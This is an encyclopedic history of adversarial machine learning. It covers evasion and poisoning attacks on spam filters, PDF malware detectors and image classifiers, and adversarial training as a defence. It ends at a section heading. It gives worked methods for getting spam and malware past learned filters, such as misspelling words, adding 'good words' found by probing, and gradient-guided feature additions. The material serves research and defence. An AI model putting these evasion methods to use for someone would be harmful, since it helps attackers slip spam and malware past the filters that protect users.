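# Adversarial examples and adversarial training: academic and industry origins

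## Background: how a classifier is fooled and trained to resist

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a trained model give a wrong output. In the tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter give a typical example, a photograph of a pig that an image classifier labels "pig" with 91% confidence. When they add a noise-like pattern, scaled by a factor of 0.005 so that the picture looks the same to a person, the classifier labels it "airliner" with 99% confidence. In adversarial training, developers generate adversarial examples against a model while training it, label them correctly and train the model on them, so that the finished model resists changes of that kind.

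Security researchers had an older term, evasion attack, for altering an input at test time (after training) so that the classifier mislabels it. A poisoning attack corrupts the training data instead.

Three groups dominate the early history. One, at the University of Cagliari in Italy, came from computer security, where spammers and malware writers already rework their material to get past filters. In 2013 this group and co-authors in Potsdam and Tübingen attacked several kinds of classifier by following gradients, in the conference paper *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013), which went online in 2017. In December 2013, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues at Google, New York University and the University of Montreal, reported the same weakness in deep neural networks and coined the term "adversarial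 examples". This second team had been studying how networks represent images and, according to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), had expected that changing a network's answer would take a visible change to the object or its background. Aleksander Mądry's group at MIT followed in 2017 with a method of adversarial training that Biggio (2025), in a later talk also titled *Wild Patterns*, credits as the first to hold up against many attack algorithms.

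### Scores, boundaries and two kinds of gradient

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns a label. For a 28 by 28 pixel greyscale image, the list has 784 brightness values, one per pixel, usually on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). With only two classes, the function can compute a single score g(x) for an input x and compare it with a threshold. Biggio and colleagues label an input legitimate if its score is below zero and malicious otherwise. The inputs whose score is exactly zero form the decision boundary, and fooling the classifier means changing an input so that it crosses this boundary.

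Networks with many classes produce one number per class. A last step, the softmax, turns these numbers into values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016) explain in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that users treat these values as probabilities, and that the label is the class with the highest value. The decision boundary lies wherever two classes tie for the highest value.

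The function's weights determine what it computes, and training sets them using a loss, a number that measures how wrong an output is. A common loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. A probability of 0.99 yields a loss of about 0.01, while a probability of 0.01 yields a loss of about 4.6. For each batch of examples, the training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, each measuring how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. The program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many times.

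An attacker can use the same method that training uses. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), a set of MIT lecture notes, describes training as holding the examples fixed and looking for weights that make the loss small, and an attack as holding the weights fixed and looking for a change to the input that makes the loss large. The attacker therefore needs the gradient with respect to the input, which gives how fast the loss would rise if each pixel grew brighter. The chain rule gives this gradient as well as the weight gradient, so the attacker can compute it for all 784 pixels in one pass through the network instead of testing each pixel separately.

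### Four features and a flipped label

Take a classifier with four features, each between 0 and 1, and the score

g(x) = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ − 2x₄

The classifier assigns label A when the score is zero or more and label B when it is negative. The input (0.60, 0.20, 0.55, 0.40) belongs to class A. Its score is 1.20 − 0.60 + 0.55 − 0.80 = 0.35, so the classifier labels it correctly.

Suppose an attacker can change each feature by at most 0.05. The gradient of a linear score with respect to the input is the list of weights, (2, −3, 1, −2), so the attacker lowers the features with positive weights and raises those with negative ones. The altered input is (0.55, 0.25, 0.50, 0.45). Its score is 1.10 − 0.75 + 0.50 − 0.90 = −0.05, and the label flips to B. Each change lowered the score only a little, by 0.10, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.10, but together they lowered it by 0.40.

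Mądry and colleagues show in their notes that, in general, the largest shift in the score equals the permitted change per feature multiplied by the sum of the absolute weights. This is why the number of features matters so much. Suppose a linear classifier on 784 pixels has weights of +1 or −1. Changing every pixel by 0.05 in the direction that pushes the score toward the wrong label moves the score by 39.2. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the contributions cancel and the typical shift is about 1.4. Even in the four-feature example, only one of the sixteen possible sign patterns flips the label.

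Szegedy and colleagues found the same gap in their experiments on handwritten digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole brightness range, made the digits hardly readable, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.063 reduced a similar network's accuracy to zero.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) pointed out that linear classifiers also have this weakness, which many readers took for a peculiarity of deep networks. Unlike a linear classifier, a deep network is curved, so the slopes at the original image hold only near that image. An attacker can either use those slopes for one step, as in the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), or take many small steps and recompute the slopes at each one, as in projected gradient descent (PGD).

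The example also suggests what adversarial training does. Since an attacker can always subtract 0.05 times the sum of the absolute weights, training on altered inputs favours weights for which this sum is small compared with the score. A classifier that used only the first feature, with g(x) = 2x₁ − 1, would resist the attack, because it would give the original input a score of 0.20 and no permitted change could bring that below 0.10. But it would also ignore any information in the other three features, so it may well mislabel more unaltered inputs. Mądry and Kolter describe this kind of trade-off in their tutorial. Ordinary training uses every feature that correlates with the label, however weakly, whereas adversarial training may have to give up the weak ones and some accuracy with them.

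### How large a change the attacker may make

The change must be limited, because an attacker could otherwise replace the pig with a photograph of an airliner. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a joint guide by researchers at Google, MIT and Tübingen, give the usual condition, which is that the model misclassifies the altered input and the distance between that input and the original is at most ε (epsilon). This assumes that such a small change does not alter the true class. ε is called the perturbation budget, and the Cagliari paper writes it as d_max.

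The changes an attacker makes then depend on how one measures distance. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any one pixel, so a limit of 0.1 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 0.1. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes. Under an L1 limit, the attacker does best to concentrate the changes on a few influential pixels, and Biggio and Roli compare the result to salt and pepper scattered over the picture. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Squaring makes a large change to one pixel count disproportionately, so L2 attacks typically spread slight changes over the whole image, with larger changes to the more influential pixels.

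Two changes to a 28 by 28 image show how far the three measures can disagree:

| Change | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 784 pixels by 0.1 each | 78.4 | 2.80 | 0.1 |
| Eight pixels from black to white | 8 | 2.83 | 1 |

The two changes are almost the same size in L2. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 allows the faint overall change but not the eight white dots, and an L1 budget of 8 does the reverse, so the numerical values of budgets under different distances cannot be compared directly. In the example with four features, the label flips once the change exceeds about 0.044 in L-infinity, where every feature moves by the same amount, 0.082 in L2, where each moves in proportion to its weight, or 0.117 in L1, where only the second feature moves because its weight is the largest.

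Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these measures matches human perception exactly. Outside images, the measures may not capture what matters at all. A malware author can change a program a great deal as long as it still does its damage. A spammer has to keep the message readable, which limits how many words they can change. Carlini and colleagues call the standard limits a "highly limited" picture of real threats, but defend them, arguing that a model that fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones.

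### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model and its weights and can compute the input gradient directly. An attacker without the weights can train a surrogate model, a procedure Biggio and colleagues described in 2013. The attacker collects data similar to the target's training data, labels it with the target's outputs if possible, trains a surrogate classifier on it, and attacks the surrogate using its gradients.

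The plan works only if the examples transfer, meaning that an adversarial example made for one model also fools another. The small classifier above shows one reason they might. The attack on it used only the signs of the weights, so any surrogate with the same four signs leads to the same altered input, even if the sizes of its weights are wrong. Suppose instead that the surrogate has the wrong sign on the third feature. The attacker then raises that feature instead of lowering it, the true score falls only to 0.05, and the attack fails. With a budget of 0.06 per feature, it would have succeeded despite the error. Szegedy and colleagues found transfer between real networks with different numbers of layers, and even between networks trained on separate halves of the data, but only for a fraction of the examples.

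Carlini and colleagues want defenders to assume the white-box case by default. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the opponent knows how it works. A model that withstands fully informed attackers also withstands less informed ones, but a model that withstands less informed attackers may still fail against fully informed ones.

### Why an attack can refute robustness but not prove it

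Researchers report two figures for a defended model. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Robust accuracy is a proxy for the share of inputs on which no permitted change would fool the model, which usually cannot be measured.

If a model classifies 95 of 100 test images correctly and an attack fools it on 40 of those, 55 remain. The attack has proved that adversarial examples exist for the 40, but a better attack might also find some for the 55. The result is therefore only an upper bound: the model's true accuracy under this kind of attack is at most 55%. The same reasoning applies to the size of the change made to an image. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) notes that a successful attack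 sets an upper bound on the radius within which an input is safe, but a failed attack at some radius does not guarantee safety there.

A weak attack can make a model look much more robust than it is. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) compared a new attack with a long run of PGD on an adversarially trained digit classifier and found that their upper bounds on robust accuracy differed by more than 22 percentage points. An attack can fail even when adversarial examples exist, for example because of gradient masking, where a defence hides the useful gradients from the attacker. Random testing is no substitute for a strong attack, because it can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

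A proof can give a lower bound on robust accuracy. In the example with four features, a budget of 0.04 per feature can shift the score by at most 0.04 × 8 = 0.32. This is less than the score of 0.35, so no attack within that budget can flip the label, including attacks nobody has invented yet. If a verification program could prove the same for 30 of the 100 images, the true robust accuracy would be at least 30%, and the 25 images between 30 and 55 would remain undecided.

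The calculation is much harder for networks. For those built from ReLU units, a standard component that keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, the exact problem is NP-complete in general, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. Verifiers therefore solve a simplified version that may underestimate robustness but never overestimates it. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) did this for networks with one hidden layer by computing an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which gives a lower bound on robustness.

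Carlini and colleagues point out that proofs of robustness usually cover a specific set of inputs, such as the images in a test set, and guarantee nothing about new ones. Proofs also scale badly. Biggio notes that researchers therefore still evaluate robustness mostly by running gradient-based attacks and counting how often the classifier fails, which gives an upper bound on robustness.

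## 2004–2012: Spam filters and the first attacks on learned classifiers

In the early 2000s the standard learned spam filter was a naive Bayes classifier. During training, the filter counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and the logarithm of the ratio becomes the word's weight. A word ten times as common in spam gets a weight of about +2.3, and a word ten times as common in legitimate mail gets about −2.3. To classify a message, the filter adds up the weights of its words and compares the sum with a threshold. This makes it a linear classifier, and a spammer can defeat it by disguising words with positive weights and adding words with negative ones.

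Biggio works through a case in his 2025 talk, with a stock-market spam that opens "Start 2007 with a bang!" and a filter that blocks any message with a score above zero:

| Word | Weight | Original message | Altered message |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | +2 | present | misspelled "st4rt" |
| bang | +1 | present | misspelled "b4ng" |
| portfolio | +1 | present | present |
| winner | +1 | present | present |
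| year | +1 | present | present |
| university | −3 | absent | absent |
| campus | −4 | absent | added |
| **Score** | | **+6 (spam)** | **−1 (passed)** |

The two misspellings lower the score by 3 points, because the filter has no weight for "st4rt" or "b4ng". The added word lowers it by another 4, and a human reader can still understand the sales pitch.

Practitioners disagreed about how well such tricks worked. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) noted that vendors' opinions tended to match the kind of filter they sold. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, warned that adding innocent words would get spam past a Bayesian filter, while Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, reported little or no effect. Paul Graham, an early advocate of Bayesian filters, had argued in 2002 that a spammer would need the words most typical of each recipient's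 mail, such as the names of friends, and had no way of knowing them.

Graham-Cumming had tried the attack on POPFile, the filter he worked on, and presented the results at a spam conference at MIT in 2004. When he added random words to a short spam message, only 0.04% of the altered copies got through. He then sent 10,000 such messages to a single user, each with a remote image that sent a signal if the message had arrived, and trained a second filter on the outcomes. This gave him a small set of words that got spam through the filter. He considered the attack impractical, however, because blocking remote images stops it.

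### The spammer and the filter as players in a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) was the first formal treatment of attacks on learned classifiers. All five authors worked at the University of Washington, and a Sloan Fellowship awarded to Pedro Domingos paid for part of the research. The paper described spam filtering as a game in which each change to a message lowers the spammer's payoff and each delivered spam raises it. In the simplest experiment, adding a word subtracted 1 from the payoff and a delivery added 20, so the spammer could add up to 20 words without a net loss.

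The spammer's best move is the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the score below the threshold, which Dalvi and colleagues called the "minimum cost camouflage". If this costs more than a delivery is worth, the spammer sends the message unaltered. When every added word costs the same, the spammer starts with the words that lower the score most. When costs differ, the problem is NP-hard because it contains the knapsack problem of packing the most value into a limited weight. Dalvi and colleagues therefore rounded the scores to whole numbers and built the solution one feature at a time, recording the lowest-cost way to achieve each possible reduction in the score.

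They then designed an "adversary-aware" filter that assumes the spammer plays this way. For an incoming message x′, it adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages x that the spammer's strategy A would have turned into x′:

P(x′ | spam, after the attack) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x with A(x) = x′

A message that falls just below the threshold because of a few very innocent words now looks suspicious, since spammers could have altered many different spam messages to produce it. The calculation also clears some legitimate mail that looks like spam. If a spammer could easily have disguised such a message, it is probably legitimate, because a spammer would have disguised it.

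Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on mail from a linguistics mailing list, with 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages. Plain naive Bayes missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages. When the spammer could add words, it missed all 481, while the adversary-aware filter missed only 93. Synonym replacement was harder to counter. The plain filter missed 408 spam messages and the adversary-aware filter missed 164.

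These figures depend on generous assumptions. Each side knows the other's costs, and the spammer optimises against the plain filter without knowing that the defender has replaced it. The aware filter also differs from later adversarial training because it accounts for altered messages but isn't trained on them. Dalvi and colleagues came closer to adversarial training in a repeated version of the game, where they trained a new naive Bayes model on the altered messages in each round. When spammers overused words typical of legitimate mail, the retrained filter stopped treating those words as evidence that a message was legitimate. Spammers then dropped the words, and the filter began to treat them as evidence of legitimate mail again, so its performance kept alternating between two levels.

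### Finding a filter's weak words by sending test messages

Daniel Lowd, also at the University of Washington, and Christopher Meek of Microsoft Research objected that a real spammer does not know the filter's weights. They studied a spammer who can only send messages to a test account and see which ones the filter blocks. Lowd did part of the work while visiting Microsoft Research, with partial funding from a US National Science Foundation fellowship. The data were 500,000 messages that users of Microsoft's Hotmail service had labelled as spam or legitimate. Few users had labelled enough mail for a personal filter, so the two researchers trained one filter for everybody, which gets much less protection from the private vocabulary Graham described.

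In their 2005 conference paper *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek described how an attacker could find words that help spam get past a filter. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, then changes the accepted message word by word into the blocked one, testing each version, until the filter blocks it. The last two versions differ by a single word and lie on either side of the decision boundary. The attacker then adds each dictionary word in turn to the barely blocked version. Any word that gets it through must have a negative weight.

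To find the best words, the attacker also adds a spam-like word to the barely blocked message, so that only good words strong enough to outweigh it get the message through. The gradient of a linear score is its list of weights, so this search recovers the part of the gradient the attacker needs, using only the filter's yes-or-no answers.

Lowd and Meek compared two filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy (a form of logistic regression), by the number of added words that would get half of the blocked spam through:

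| Attack | Naive Bayes: words (test messages) | Maximum entropy: words (test messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Words chosen from public texts | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best good words found | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, as Graham-Cumming had also found, because so many spammers were already using them. The words in the first row came from comparing public collections of ordinary English with an archive of spam, which required no access to the filter.

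The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, letting through 31% less spam when both were set to block 10% of legitimate messages. But it had larger weights, so a spammer who found the right words needed fewer of them. When Lowd and Meek retrained it with a stronger penalty on large weights, the attacks needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to attack than naive Bayes.

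*Adversarial Learning*, a companion paper by Lowd and Meek (2005), proved how close such an attacker can come to the smallest change that evades the filter. If the features are continuous and the filter is linear, the attacker can get as close as they like, using a number of queries that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. If the features only record whether a word is present, deciding whether a given word can ever change a label is NP-complete. Even so, when all changes count equally, the attacker can efficiently find an evasion that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. On the Hotmail filters, the method's evasions needed at most 50% more changes than the minimum, and more than half were within 17% of it.

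Lowd and Meek found only frequent retraining effective as a defence. They added good words to the spam in a set of 5,000 messages, kept the correct labels, and retrained the filters on these messages and the original data, giving the new messages extra weight. Before retraining, the strongest attack cut the amount of spam blocked by 87% for the naive Bayes filter and by more than 99% for the maximum entropy filter. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much spam as before any attack.

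This is a form of training on adversarial examples, but the test was mild because the paper describes no new search for good words against the retrained filters. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that defenders can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

### Training for the worst case

Retraining prepares a filter for the attacks its developers have collected. Developers can instead train it against the worst change an attacker could make, whether or not anyone has made it yet. Globerson and Roweis did this in 2006 for feature deletion, where the attacker may remove up to a fixed number of features from each input. For a linear spam filter, the worst deletion removes the words that contribute most to the spam score. In Biggio's example, deleting two words can lower the score from +6 to no less than +3, and even four deletions leave it at +1, so misspelling alone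 would not easily get that message through. A guarantee against deletion does not cover added words such as "campus". Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2010) studied a related problem, in which features may be missing or corrupted when the classifier is in use.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor showed in 2009 that worst-case training of a linear support vector machine amounts to regularisation, the old statistical practice of adding a penalty on large weights to the loss. A linear support vector machine computes a score g(x) = w·x + b, where w is the list of weights and b a constant. With the two classes written as y = +1 and y = −1, its loss on one example is

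max(0, 1 − y·g(x))

The loss is zero if the score lies on the correct side of zero by at least 1, and it grows steadily as the score moves the wrong way.

Now let an attacker change every feature by up to ε. As with any linear classifier, the most they can move the score in the wrong direction is ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The worst-case loss is therefore

max(0, 1 − y·g(x) + ε‖w‖₁)

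The four-feature classifier in the background section had absolute weights summing to 8 and gave its input a score of 0.35. With ε = 0.05, the loss rises from 0.65 to 1.05, an increase of 0.05 × 8 = 0.4. An input with a score of 3 would keep a loss of zero, because the attack lowers its score only to 2.6. So if each example has its own budget, the penalty applies to some examples but not others, and the match with regularisation is only approximate.

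It becomes exact if all the training examples share one budget c, which the attacker may divide among them. Spending part of the budget on an example raises its loss by at most that part times ‖w‖₁, so the total loss can rise by at most c‖w‖₁. The attacker can reach this maximum by spending everything on one example whose loss is already above zero. Such an example always exists if no linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly. The worst-case total is then

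Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ·g(xᵢ)) + c‖w‖₁

which is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the weights. Minimising one is the same as minimising the other, so a developer can train this classifier for the worst case without generating a single adversarial example.

The right penalty depends on how the attacker's changes are measured. A limit on their L2 norm leads to a penalty on the length of the weight vector, close to the squared length that support vector machines normally penalise. A limit on their L1 norm leads to a penalty on the largest absolute weight. Biggio describes this penalty as optimal against attacks on Android malware detectors that alter only a few features. Penalising the largest weight also fits what Lowd and Meek saw in their filters, where a few very negative weights gave spammers most of their advantage.

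No such shortcut is exact for a nonlinear classifier. Biggio gives an approximate version that holds only where the loss is nearly linear. Its penalty is ε times the sum of the absolute slopes of the loss with respect to the input. Nearly all the work up to this point concerned linear classifiers, and some researchers still expected nonlinear ones to be safer.

### From separate attacks to a research field

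In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) at the University of California, Berkeley, put the various attacks into one scheme, classifying them by what the attacker can influence, what damage they want and how specific their target is. "Causative" attacks alter the training data and correspond to poisoning. "Exploratory" attacks leave training alone and include evasion and probing a classifier for information. An integrity attack gets harmful inputs accepted, while an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes useless. The target may be one particular input or any input that works.

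The scheme distinguished adding good words to a message from corrupting a filter's training data, both of which people in the spam trade called "Bayesian poisoning". It also drew attention to attacks that few had considered. Barreno and colleagues proposed regularisation as a defence against poisoning, arguing that a constrained classifier depends less on any individual training example, though they called their ideas on defence speculative.

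Members of the Berkeley group later carried out several poisoning attacks, which Huang, Joseph and colleagues reviewed in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011). In one, the attacker sends e-mails containing an entire dictionary to a user of the spam filter SpamBayes. Once the filter has trained on them as spam, it treats ordinary words as signs of spam and blocks legitimate mail, so the user may well switch it off. In another, the attacker adds meaningless traffic to a computer network, a little more each week, so that a detector trained on that traffic comes to treat large surges as normal. After only a few weeks of 5% or 15% increases, the detector missed many more of the later attacks.

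Poisoning could also be inefficient. When Graham-Cumming tried to dilute a filter's spam weights by sending it spam messages that each contained one random word, he needed 341,700 of them to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages delivered.

By then researchers had begun to organise. Biggio and Roli list a 2007 workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning* that followed it. Computer-security researchers had their own series, the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security (AISec). Its fourth edition was in 2011 and its tenth in 2017, which suggests it began in 2008, although Biggio's talk lists the first edition under 2004–2006. In a paper at the 2011 edition, Huang and colleagues still called adversarial machine learning "an emerging field of study". The five authors worked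 at Intel Labs, Microsoft Research, Berkeley and the University of Tübingen, so companies were involved as well as universities.

The Tübingen author, Blaine Nelson, had been at Berkeley when the group published its scheme. He then worked with Biggio of Cagliari and Pavel Laskov on *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They assumed an attacker who knows the learning algorithm and the training data. They conceded that knowing the data is generally unrealistic, but argued that a real attacker could collect a substitute set from the same source. Their attack adds a malicious training example and follows a gradient to move it, step by step, to where it does the most damage to the trained classifier. ICML gave the paper its Test of Time award in 2022.

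## 2013: The Cagliari evasion attack

Pavel Laskov, a co-author of the 2012 poisoning paper, was also working on detecting malware in PDF files with his doctoral student Nedim Šrndić at the University of Tübingen. A PDF file consists of nested objects, and malicious files tend to contain objects in places where ordinary files do not. *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2013) used the paths to these objects as features. For example, the path "/OpenAction/JS" indicates a JavaScript program that runs when someone opens the file. The classifiers used only which paths occurred, without examining the programs themselves, and caught up to 99.88% of malicious files in laboratory tests.

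Šrndić and Laskov then tried to evade their own classifiers. They assumed that an attacker could add objects to a malicious file but not remove any, because removal might break the malware. A decision tree, which classifies a file through a chain of yes-or-no tests, failed after one well-chosen addition. A linear support vector machine failed when they added the features with the most negative weights. The same additions did not fool a support vector machine with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, a nonlinear classifier that scores a file by its similarity to stored training examples.

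They therefore tried the strongest attack they could conceive. They picked the benign file that the RBF machine classified most confidently and copied all its features into the feature lists of 5,000 malicious files. The RBF machine then missed 30 malicious files, up from 28. Šrndić and Laskov reported this as a success rate of 0.025%, although two in 5,000 is 0.04%. The same attack cut the linear machine's detection rate to about 50%.

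When Šrndić and Laskov presented the detector at a security conference in San Diego in February 2013, they had no rigorous explanation for this result. They guessed that the RBF machine's nonlinear transformation, which is hard to invert, obscures the features the machine really uses. Since the linear machine had failed under the same attack, they concluded that the robustness must come from the nonlinearity.

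### An attack too weak for its conclusion

Biggio and Roli later explained why the experiment could not support that conclusion. A classifier that withstands an attack designed for a different classifier may still fail against an attack designed for it. Copying benign features works well against a linear classifier, because each added feature shifts the score by the same amount whatever else the file contains. In an RBF machine, the effect of one feature depends on all the others. Copying also left the malicious features in place, so the result was a mixture of the two files, possibly unlike anything in the training data. Šrndić and Laskov had used the classifier's score only to choose the benign file, and then added the same features to all 5,000 malicious files.

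Biggio and Roli recall asking what would happen if the attacker designed the changes for the nonlinear classifier. The attacker would need to know which features matter most for a particular file, and the gradient of the score with respect to the input provides this. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov had already used a gradient to place poisoned training examples. On the *Talks* page of his website, Biggio presents the evasion attack as the next step.

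Biggio and colleagues published the attack later in 2013 at ECML PKDD, a European machine-learning conference. Five of the eight authors worked at the University of Cagliari and one, Blaine Nelson, at the University of Potsdam. The other two were Šrndić and Laskov, who helped to refute their own explanation. The regional government of Sardinia funded Davide Maiorca's doctoral scholarship and two projects behind the research, one of them on sharing multimedia data securely over social networks. The Alexander von Humboldt Foundation supported Nelson. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning and Security of Non-Executable Files* (2017), Šrndić credits the German Research Foundation and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security with funding much of his work. None of the eight authors listed a company affiliation.

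### Minimising the score within a budget

The attacker starts from a malicious input x⁰ and looks for the altered input x with the lowest score:

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

To evade the classifier, an attacker only has to push the score just below zero. But a defender could catch such an input by moving the threshold slightly, so Biggio and colleagues had the attacker push the score as low as possible within a limit on how much the input could change. A very low score also leaves a margin for error if the attacker knows the classifier only approximately.

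The distance d should reflect how much effort the changes require from the attacker. Further constraints depend on the application. A pixel has to stay between black and white, and if the attacker can add objects to a file but not remove them, the features that count those objects can only increase.

Earlier evasion attacks had covered linear classifiers and some others with simply shaped decision boundaries. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF malware detectors, describes earlier attacks in that field as heuristics that worked against linear classifiers. The 2013 attack applied to any classifier with a differentiable score. Biggio and colleagues credited the idea to "discriminative directions", a technique Polina Golland published in 2002.

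### The input gradient of three classifiers

A linear classifier's gradient is its weight vector w, which is the same for every input. The attacker therefore changes the feature that lowers the score most until that feature reaches its limit, then moves to the next.

An RBF support vector machine compares the input with its training examples xᵢ:

g(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

Here yᵢ is +1 for a malicious example and −1 for a legitimate one, αᵢ is the weight that training gave the example, and γ determines how quickly similarity fades with distance. The gradient is

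∇g(x) = −2γ Σ αᵢyᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)(x − xᵢ)

An attacker who follows the gradient downhill moves away from nearby malicious examples and toward nearby legitimate ones, while distant examples have almost no influence. Šrndić and Laskov had thought the nonlinear transformation hard to invert, but the attacker doesn't need to invert it. The attacker needs only the gradient at the current input, which this formula gives directly.

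The third classifier was a neural network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit k adds up the inputs, weighted by vₖⱼ, and passes the sum through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This gives the unit's output δₖ. The network then adds up these outputs, weighted by wₖ, and applies another sigmoid to obtain g(x). By the chain rule, the slope with respect to input feature j is

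∂g/∂xⱼ = g(1 − g) Σₖ wₖ δₖ(1 − δₖ) vₖⱼ

The factors g(1 − g) and δₖ(1 − δₖ) come from the sigmoids and shrink toward 0 as the sigmoids' inputs move away from 0. If the final sum is 0, then g is 0.5 and the first factor is 0.25. If the sum is 8, then g is about 0.9997 and the factor is about 0.0003, roughly 750 times smaller. The attacker therefore gets less information from the gradient about how to change a file as the network becomes more confident that the file is malicious.

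### When the gradient leads nowhere

RBF machines have flat regions too, far from any training data, where every exponential is close to zero and the score is close to the constant b. A one-feature example shows how an attack can end up there. Take a machine with one malicious training example at 2 and one legitimate example at 6:

g(x) = exp(−(x − 2)²) − exp(−(x − 6)²) + 0.1

The attack starts at x = 1.5, where the score is 0.88. The inputs that the machine classifies as legitimate lie to the right, around x = 6. But gradient descent moves left, because the score falls in that direction as the input gets farther from the malicious example. At x = −1 the score has levelled off at 0.1, and the machine still classifies the input as malicious.

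Biggio and colleagues added a term that draws the attack toward legitimate samples. The attacker now minimises

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σ exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h)

where the sum covers n legitimate samples. The sum is large where such samples are dense, h sets how far the pull of each sample reaches, and λ sets the weight of the whole term. In the one-feature example with λ = 20 and h = 2, the density term has a slope of 1.05 at the starting point and outweighs the score's slope of 0.78, so the input moves right. Its score first climbs to 1.1 as it passes the malicious example, then falls, and drops below zero at about x = 4.5.

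This attack would fail at any budget without the density term, but it succeeds with a budget of about 3 when the term is included. Biggio and colleagues described the same trade-off in general, noting that the term makes evasion more likely but can require more changes because the input no longer follows the path of steepest descent. They called it the mimicry component because it makes the altered inputs resemble legitimate ones. It also leads the attack to regions with plenty of training data, where a surrogate model's outputs are more likely to match the real classifier's.

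The attack, which they set out as Algorithm 1, then proceeds as follows:

1. Start at the original malicious input x⁰.
2. Compute the gradient of F at the current input and rescale it to length 1.
3. Move the input by a fixed step t in the opposite direction.
4. If the new input is farther than d_max from x⁰, project it back onto the boundary of the permitted region.
5. Repeat from step 2 until a step lowers F by less than a small preset amount.

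Projection usually moves the input to the nearest permitted point. If the budget limits the L2 distance and a step has taken the input to 1.25 times d_max from the original, projection multiplies the total change by 0.8. Later steps can then move the input along the boundary, which may lower the score without increasing the distance. Researchers later gave the name projected gradient descent (PGD) to this combination of gradient steps and projections.

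The rescaling in step 2 prevents a small gradient from shortening the steps. But on a flat part of g, the score hardly changes from one step to the next, so without the density term the rule in step 5 soon ends the search. With the density term, only the legitimate samples determine the direction there. The stopping rule as printed subtracts the old value of F from the new one, which would end the search after the first successful step, so Biggio and colleagues presumably swapped the two values by mistake.

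Features that count things, such as how often a keyword appears in a file, must stay whole numbers, so the attacker chooses the valid neighbouring input whose change best matches the downhill direction. Decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers have no useful gradient. Biggio and colleagues expected a search guided by something like the density term to work on them, but left this to future work.

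### Turning a 3 into a 7

The first experiment used handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images. Biggio and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine on 100 images to tell 3s from 7s, then altered a 3 until the machine classified it as a 7. They limited the L1 distance, the sum of the changes to all pixels, to 5,000 grey levels. On a scale of 255 per pixel, that is about as much as turning 20 pixels from black to white. The attack took 500 steps of 10 grey levels each.

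Without the density term, the score dropped quickly, and the machine reliably misclassified an image that only weakly resembled a 7. With λ = 10, the score fell more slowly, and the final image looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7. The density term was unnecessary here because the linear machine was easy to evade. Biggio and colleagues were not trying to make the changes invisible, which spammers and malware authors seldom need to do.

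Biggio's 2022 course slides, *Evasion Attacks / Adversarial Examples*, describe the classifier in this example as a nonlinear RBF machine, but the original paper describes it as linear. If it was linear, the paper's evidence against nonlinear classifiers comes entirely from its second experiment.

### Adding keywords to malicious PDFs

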